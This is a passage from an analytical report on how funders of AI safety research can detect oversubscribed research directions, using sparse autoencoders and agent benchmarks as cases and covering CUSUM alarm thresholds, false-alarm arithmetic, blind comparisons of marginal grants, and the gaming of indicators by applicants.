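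A funder watching interpretability's share of safety papers would have seen no warning, because in Silva's data that share fell between 2020 and 2025. Over the same period, research on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% of safety papers to 60%. Nobody appears to have calculated near-duplicates, novelty or diffusion for interpretability year by year, so we can't say when those indicators would have raised an alarm.

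### Whether program data came first

MATS decided in spring 2024 that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented, almost a year before Google DeepMind's team stepped back. Rocket and colleagues based this judgment on the mix of talks in a single cohort. MATS could have noticed the imbalance even earlier, because applications for that cohort had come in before Neel Nanda's 30 trainees started on 20 November 2023.

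Whether this came before the paper counts would have triggered an alarm depends on the missing 2022 figure. If the alarm would have come at the end of 2023, program data gave only a month or two of extra warning, and MATS made its decision several months after the alarm. If it would have come at the end of 2025, MATS made its decision more than a year and a half earlier. Program data could plausibly lead paper counts by about a year, given how long papers take to write, but this case doesn't establish that.

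The case also fails most of the requirements for a fair test. MATS set no threshold in advance and predicted no specific event. It was concerned about the balance of topics, not about any weakness in sparse autoencoders. We don't have a list of other topics that training programs considered over-represented, so we can't count the false alarms.

The two events also weren't independent. Nanda mentored about a sixth of the MATS cohort and co-wrote the Google DeepMind post, so the apparent signal and its later confirmation partly reflect one researcher's interests at two different times.

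### Whether papers kept growing

The jump to 100 papers in 2025 is weak evidence that researchers ignored Google DeepMind's change of course, because most of them couldn't have responded in time. Four of the five conferences had submission deadlines before the announcement, and those four accepted 73% of the study's 2025 papers. The first year in which all the conferences' papers were submitted after the announcement was 2026, but Khanbayov and Kurban's data stop in 2025.

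The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers a later period. Of the 138 sparse autoencoder studies they included, 1 dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They warn that this is not a growth curve, because they selected the studies for a review and dated each one by the version they used, so a 2024 preprint presented at a 2025 conference counts towards 2025. Still, the figures make it unlikely that work on sparse autoencoders collapsed.

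The kind of work may have changed. Studies mainly about the design of sparse autoencoders fell from 12 in 2025 (23% of that year's studies) to 10 in 2026 (15%). Studies of non-text data, such as speech and images, rose from 1 to 11, and studies of safety and alignment rose from 6 to 9. This roughly matches Smith and colleagues' recommendation to put less effort into small improvements to the method. But the survey may have covered recent work on speech and images better than earlier work, and the 2026 counts cover only part of the year.

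Continued growth wouldn't settle whether the direction was oversubscribed. Other researchers might have had good reasons to disagree with Google DeepMind's team, or they might equally have kept joining because they would still get credit for a paper, as in Kleinberg and Oren's model.

### What one team's retreat can show

Sparse autoencoders are only one part of mechanistic interpretability, so the Google DeepMind team's decision is weak evidence about the whole direction. The team moved to other interpretability questions, such as the inner workings of models trained to be deceptive. Besides sparse autoencoders, Barez and colleagues cover methods that trace how a network's parts work together, compare two versions of a model, or follow a model's internal changes during training. They describe six research orientations, from the pragmatic approach that Nanda favours to an ambitious one that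 seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

The conference counts and MATS's figures cover mechanistic interpretability, while the retreat was from one family of methods within it. Lamsiyah and colleagues' list is closer to the right subject. Its rise from 1 study to 18 would have passed the 2.5-fold threshold at the end of 2024, three months before the retreat, and its rise from 18 to 53 would have passed it again at the end of 2025. However, they compiled the list in 2026, so a funder couldn't have used it at the time.

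Researchers also disagreed about what the negative results meant. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion of the post that the harmful-request test was not a good test of sparse autoencoders. Even if a sparse autoencoder separated a model's concepts perfectly, Marks wrote, classifiers that used a few of its features might not do much better than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Marks thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers cope better with new data when they depend on only a few concepts, an idea Marks considered fairly weakly supported. Marks also thought that when a simple non-interpretability method wins, researchers should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, which would mean the team's evidence affects a much larger direction than the one it stepped back from.

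Nanda replied that the decision was based on several failed attempts and a growing list of technical problems, and that a method this promising should have had more obvious uses by then. Both arguments have some merit. The harmful-request test is weak evidence on its own, but the lack of strong results across several groups and tasks is harder to dismiss.

Other experts drew opposite conclusions at about the same time. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued in May that the whole direction had produced almost no returns and deserved fewer resources. Its author works on a competing approach that studies patterns across many neurons. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for more work on mechanistic interpretability. Because the experts didn't agree that the direction had become oversubscribed, a back-test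 has no agreed event to measure the indicators against.

The team's decision is still better evidence than a commentator's opinion, because a team choosing its next project also compares the direction with the best alternative. But this team made that comparison for its own staff, who had already spent more than a year on the method and had unusual access to models and computing. A new team with a different idea might have had more to contribute.

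A direction with too many teams is different from one whose main method has disappointed. In the earlier example of teams that share a doubtful method, evidence that the method doesn't work lowers the value of every team, including the first. This seems closer to what happened with sparse autoencoders. Paper counts and application shares measure how many researchers have arrived, so funders can't use them to predict the result of an experiment nobody has run. A funder who wanted earlier warning in 2024 would have done better to pay someone to compare sparse autoencoders with linear probes.

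### Agent benchmarks after a funding call

None of these surges began with a funding call that named the topic, which is the case that matters most to a funder. Benchmarks for AI agents may be an example of one that did. These agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as browsing the web or writing and running code. In late 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that test how well agents based on language models do realistic tasks.

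Khanbayov and Kurban found 1 conference paper on agents in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 51 in 2025. The twelvefold rise in 2024 was far above the 2.5-fold threshold, so the rule would have raised an alarm at the end of that year, about a year after the call, if the papers came from at least three conferences.

We can't tell from these counts whether the call had any effect. They cover all research on agents, only some of which concerns benchmarks. Even the size of the topic is uncertain, because the study tracks four overlapping keywords that together account for more than 150 papers in 2025. Language models were also becoming much better at using tools in these years, which would have attracted researchers to agents even without funding.

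The timing is another reason to doubt that the call caused the first jump. Grants from a call in late 2023 would have started in 2024, and most projects take at least six months before a paper is ready to submit, so few of the 12 papers from 2024 could have come from those grants. The call could have contributed more to the rise in 2025, or encouraged people who never received a grant.

To separate the call's effect from general enthusiasm for agents, a funder would need yearly counts of agent benchmarks alone, starting before the call. It could then check how many of the benchmark papers acknowledge a grant from the program, and compare the growth in agent benchmarks with the growth in benchmarks for another fast-growing ability that had no call. Open Philanthropy would also need to count the proposals it received for each type of task, since several teams proposing to test agents on the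 same websites would be an earlier sign of crowding than published papers.

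## Setting alarm levels and acting on an alarm

A funder should decide what level of an indicator counts as an alarm before it sees the numbers. Most alarms will probably be false, so the first response should take little effort. A good first response is to compare the direction's weakest funded projects with the best projects the funder turned down in other directions.

### A reading schedule

The schedule depends mainly on when new data arrive.

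| When | What to read | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Each application round | The direction's share of applications, shortlist and awards; how much of it is relabelled work; near-duplicates, compared with a control topic | An analyst, with two readers to confirm near-duplicates |
| Each quarter | The number and share of new preprints; the percentage of their references that go to the direction's own papers | The analyst |
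| Each year | Novelty in equal-sized samples; how far citations to older papers spread; the classifier's error rates on a fresh sample | The analyst, with outside experts for a blind reading |

Quarterly counts will be very noisy for a small direction. Mechanistic interpretability had 27 conference papers in 2024, or about seven a quarter, and a count that small can easily halve or nearly double by chance. The analyst should therefore use the total for the last four quarters.

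In a funding organisation, the analyst should report the numbers, and a research director should decide how many false alarms are acceptable and set the alarm level accordingly. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models a similar division, in which an analyst warns a decision-maker and is assumed not to express preferences of their own. Neither the analyst nor the research director should mentor in the direction or run the program that pays for it.

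### Adding up small rises

A direction's share can rise by a point or two and stay there without any single round looking unusual. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects such a rise by adding up small differences over several rounds. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the rule for an upward shift, which for a share becomes:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + share − expected share − k)

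The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a level h. The funder subtracts k from the total every round so that chance fluctuations don't build up, and sets k to half the rise it wants to detect. No other rule with the same average time between false alarms detects a rise of that size sooner on average.

Suppose a direction's expected share is 10%, and earlier rounds varied around that figure with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The funder wants to detect a lasting rise of two points, so k is one point. It sets h at 4.5 points.

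| Round | Share | Share minus 11% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12% | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8% | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 12% | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 13% | +2 | 3 |
| 7 | 11% | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 13% | +2 | 5 (alarm) |

*Invented figures.*

The highest share, 13%, is only 1.5 standard deviations above the expected 10%, so a funder looking at each round separately would probably have noticed nothing. The total was last zero in round 4, so the best estimate is that the rise began in round 5. If the direction was already growing before the program, the funder should replace the fixed 10% with the share it had projected for each round.

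Bourazas also gives a version for counts, which suits a small direction. If the direction usually gets four applications a round and the funder wants to detect a rise to eight, the funder subtracts (8 − 4) ÷ (ln 8 − ln 4), or about 5.8, from each round's count and adds the result to the total.

### Speed against false alarms

A lower alarm level detects a rise sooner but causes more false alarms. Bourazas's formulas give these averages for the example above:

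| Alarm level (points) | Rounds between false alarms | Rounds to detect a lasting two-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 4.5 | 50 | 4.9 |
| 5.7 | 100 | 6.1 |
| 7.0 | 200 | 7.4 |

With two rounds a year, the 4.5-point level would take about two and a half years to detect the rise. It would produce one false alarm every 50 rounds in a single area, so a funder watching all 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call would get one roughly every two or three rounds. At the 7.0-point level, the funder would get one about every ten rounds.

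Few programs last 50 rounds, so the chance of a false alarm during the program may be more useful than the average time between false alarms. At the 4.5-point level, that chance is a little under 20% over ten rounds. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes how a hospital can set the level based on the chance of a false alarm it will accept. The analyst simulates many series in which nothing changes, each as long as the planned monitoring, and records the highest total in each. If a 10% chance is acceptable, the analyst picks the level that only 10% of these totals exceed.

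These figures assume that each round's departure from the expected share is independent of the last, which is unlikely because a topic that is popular one year is usually still popular the next. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between successive values cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. The standard remedy is to model the persistence using data from a quiet period and apply the chart to the model's prediction errors. A new program won't have enough quiet rounds for this, so it should include some persistence in its simulations and accept a higher alarm level.

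### Why most alarms will be false

Even a fairly good indicator will usually be wrong when it raises an alarm about something rare. The chance that an alarm is right is:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the fraction of quiet cases that raise an alarm. The examples below use a recall of 63% and a false alarm rate of 27%, both from Khanbayov and Kurban's test of growth, only to illustrate the arithmetic.

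Suppose a funder watches 200 directions and 27 of them (13.5%) are about to become oversubscribed. The indicator catches 17 of the 27 but also raises 47 false alarms among the other 173, so about 27% of its alarms are right. If only 10 directions (5%) are about to become oversubscribed, it catches about six of them and raises 51 false alarms, so only 11% of its alarms are right.

The funder could wait until two indicators agree. If both have the same error rates and their errors are independent, this raises precision but misses more cases:

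| Alarm when | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision at 13.5% base rate | Precision at 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator fires | 63% | 27% | 27% | 11% |
| Both of two fire | 40% | 7% | 46% | 22% |
| Either of two fires | 86% | 47% | 22% | 9% |

Real indicators aren't independent, because the same events affect several of them. If a classifier wrongly adds 20 similar applications to a direction, both its share and its number of near-duplicates may rise. Growth alone also raises the near-duplicate count unless the funder adjusts it for size. Suppose that when one indicator gives a false alarm, the other does too 60% of the time, and that when one detects a real case, the other does too 80% of the time. Requiring both alarms would then raise precision from 27% to only about 33% at the higher base rate.

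### Pairing quantity with return

A funder should pair a measure of quantity, such as the direction's share, with a measure of return, such as near-duplicates or novelty, because the two tend to go wrong for different reasons. A breakthrough can raise a healthy direction's share without making its projects more alike. Language models can make proposals more alike even in a direction that isn't growing.

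| Share | Return | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Holding up | New questions or better tools are attracting researchers | Keep funding and keep watching |
| Rising | Falling | The direction may be crowded | Run the blind comparison |
| Steady or falling | Falling | The main method has stalled or the questions are running out | Test the method against a simpler one |
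| Steady or falling | Holding up | No sign of crowding | Consider whether the direction needs more money |

Near-duplicates are a better measure of return for an early alarm than novelty in published papers, because the funder can count them in the same applications it uses to calculate the share. Novelty can be measured only a year or more later, but it can then confirm or contradict the first reading.

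If return falls while the share is steady but the number of projects has tripled, the blind comparison is worth running too.

### Comparing projects at the margin

A funder's own records contain good proxies for a direction's next project and for the best unfunded project elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund scores applications from −5 to +5 and funds those above a threshold. It has moved that threshold between 2.0 and 2.9 as its money and applications changed. It scores precisely only near the threshold, where this comparison needs precision.

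The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* gives lightly fictionalised examples of grants the fund narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. One is $6,000 for a part-time project to replace parts of a sparse autoencoder with readable programs, and another is $105,000 for work on standards for screening synthetic DNA orders. The fund was therefore already comparing very different projects on a single scale.

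After an alarm, a funder could run the comparison in four steps:

1. Take the lowest-scoring projects it funded in the direction and the highest-scoring ones it rejected elsewhere, and pair projects of similar cost.
2. Rewrite every proposal in the same short format, without names, institutions, scores or the funding decision. Reviewers will still see the topic, so add some pairs from other directions and don't reveal which direction raised the alarm.
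3. Ask reviewers from several directions which project in each pair they would fund. Have them discuss disagreements, choose again and rate their confidence.
4. Count how often the project from elsewhere wins.

The discussion is important because experienced researchers often disagree about proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Before discussion, researchers' preferences between two proposals agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence, and to 77% when the two scores also differed by at least two points out of five. Projects near a funding threshold are close in quality, so the lower figures are more relevant here.

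Reviewers with more time might do better. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal. The best language model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' final preferences on 60% of pairs, which doesn't justify replacing a funder's reviewers with a language model.

The number of pairs the funder needs depends on these levels of agreement. If two reviewers make independent errors, 53% agreement means that each picks the better project about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement means that each does so 80% of the time. Suppose the project from elsewhere really is better in 90% of pairs. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time would then prefer the project from elsewhere in 74% of all pairs, and about 32 pairs would usually be enough to rule out chance.

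If the outside project is better in only 70% of pairs, the same reviewers would need about 135 pairs, and reviewers who are right 62% of the time would need about 800. Few funders have that many projects near the threshold, so one comparison can reliably detect only a large difference. A close result therefore doesn't rule out oversubscription.

If the outside projects clearly win, the funder can set a higher standard for new projects in the direction at the next round. If the result is unclear, the funder can reset the running total to zero and continue monitoring, as recommended in the hospital method after an investigation. If the alarm goes off again, the funder can add the new pairs to the old ones.

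### The cost of acting too early or too late

Moving money as soon as an alarm goes off can do more harm than good. In the earlier example of independent teams, the crowded problem is the better one to fund for the first sixteen teams. Suppose a funder responds to a false alarm after the tenth team by assigning the next six to the neglected problem. They add 11.4 percentage points to the chance of solving that problem, but would have added 16.3 points to the chance of solving the crowded one, which is 4.9 points more.

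If the funder misses the turning point and puts six more teams on the crowded problem after the sixteenth, those teams add 8.7 points instead of 11.4, a loss of 2.7. Acting six teams too early is therefore worse than acting six teams too late, and at a precision of 27% there would be almost three false alarms for each correct one. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) describes the same difficulty with predicting crises. When crises are rare and the model is imperfect, policymakers can easily do better by never signalling a crisis than by following the model, unless they care much more about missing a crisis than about false alarms.

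The calculation changes if an alarm only triggers a comparison. Three reviewers who each spend half an hour on each of 64 proposals, at £100 an hour, would cost £9,600. At a precision of 27%, the funder would pay for about four comparisons per correct alarm, or roughly £36,000. Grants in the Alignment Project's first round averaged about £450,000, so six grants would cost £2.7 million. In the example of acting too late, the funder lost about a quarter of the value it could have got, or roughly £650,000. The comparisons would still be worth their cost if the base rate were 5%, which would mean about nine comparisons per correct alarm, and if they identified only half of the real cases.

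Because a false alarm does little harm under this plan, the funder can set a low alarm level. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) warns that ordinary significance tests give more weight to avoiding false alarms than to avoiding misses, which is dangerous when a miss is a catastrophe. Missing an oversubscribed direction isn't a catastrophe, but the funder still has no reason to adopt the conventional 5% limit on false alarms.

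Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, recommend choosing the threshold in advance, based on how harmful a missed crisis is relative to a false alarm. They found that this gave more stable thresholds and better predictions on new data than choosing the threshold that best fitted past crises.

The funder should keep paying existing grants while it investigates. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied delays of more than 30 days in NIH grants that were eventually renewed. In laboratories with only one such grant, a delay made staff 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to stop working in the US. About half of those people appear to have left the country for good. Staff who kept working in the US earned 20% less than those in similar laboratories without a delay.

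The delays affected graduate students and postdoctoral researchers most. They had no detectable effect on whether faculty kept working, and no effect in laboratories with several grants. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that even a brief gap can be harmful.

Alignment researchers may find other work more easily than biomedical researchers, but many depend on a single funder. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants averaged $34,600 in the year to March 2023, and many of its example grants are stipends for one person. A false alarm that delayed renewals by two months could drive some of these researchers out of the field.

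Acting late also harms people, for example when a program keeps training students for a direction that is about to lose its audience. Grants can continue for years after that happens. A funder can reduce this harm without interrupting anyone's salary by recruiting fewer newcomers while it investigates.

### When applicants know the measures

Applicants who know which measures a funder uses can adapt their proposals to them. A single applicant barely affects a direction's share, but can benefit from appearing to belong to another direction. If the funder sets a higher standard for interpretability, an applicant can describe an interpretability project as an evaluation of AI models. If many applicants do this, interpretability's share will fall without any change in the work, just as relabelling may have raised it earlier. The funder should therefore classify projects by their questions and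 methods, and ignore the topic that applicants choose on the form.

Published warnings can also attract researchers to the topics they flag. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest choosing a direction by criteria much like those in their warning rule. If many researchers did this, flagging a topic would make it more crowded.

The h-index is a well-documented example of an indicator that became less informative. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared it with scientific awards for the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields. In physics, the correlation fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. The average number of coauthors per paper among these physicists rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. A version of the h-index that divides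 each citation among a paper's authors had an average correlation with awards across all four fields of 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019, while the ordinary h-index's correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

This decline doesn't prove that scientists were gaming the index, because large physics experiments have other reasons to list thousands of authors. In *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, Fire and Guestrin (2018) analysed more than 120 million papers and argue that publication counts, citations and journal rankings became poor measures because researchers pursued them as targets, partly through self-citation and longer reference lists. Their evidence is historical, so it can't fully separate gaming from other changes in publishing. A funder needs to recheck its indicators regularly whether or not gaming is the cause.

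Language models make some indicators easier to inflate. Qian and colleagues found that NIH awards whose abstracts showed heavy use of language models led to about 5% more papers than those with light use, but did not clearly increase the number of highly cited papers. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 (cited in You et al.), an assistant checked authors' answers to a list of questions about their papers. It improved compliance, but authors could fool it with made-up justifications.

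You et al. also model how a researcher divides effort between real work and looking good. The researcher puts effort into real work until the gain from a little more equals (1 − q) × γ, where q is the chance that someone checks the claims and γ is the gain from looking good when nobody does. Suppose the gain from extra real work falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the researcher does more of it, and γ is 0.8. With a 90% chance of a check, the researcher puts 92% of their effort into real work. With a 10% chance, this share falls to 28%, and if better writing tools then raise γ to 1.2, it falls to zero. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that a funder should read a random sample of proposals in full, including some that raised no concern.

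Applicants can most easily game measures based on wording they choose freely, such as technical terms, reference lists and topic labels. Embedding-based measures are harder to game by simple rewording, as Qian and colleagues' test with rewritten abstracts showed. But those rewrites weren't aimed at changing the score. An applicant could generate 20 versions of a proposal and submit the one least like known projects.

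Near-duplicate proposals are harder to disguise when readers compare the full plans, especially if the funder later holds grantees to the methods they promised. The measures hardest to game depend on other people's work, such as whether an independent team can reproduce a result. They are also among the slowest, so a funder will have to rely partly on measures that are easier to game for its early alarms. It can tell applicants what it measures without disclosing the alarm level or which proposals it will read in full.
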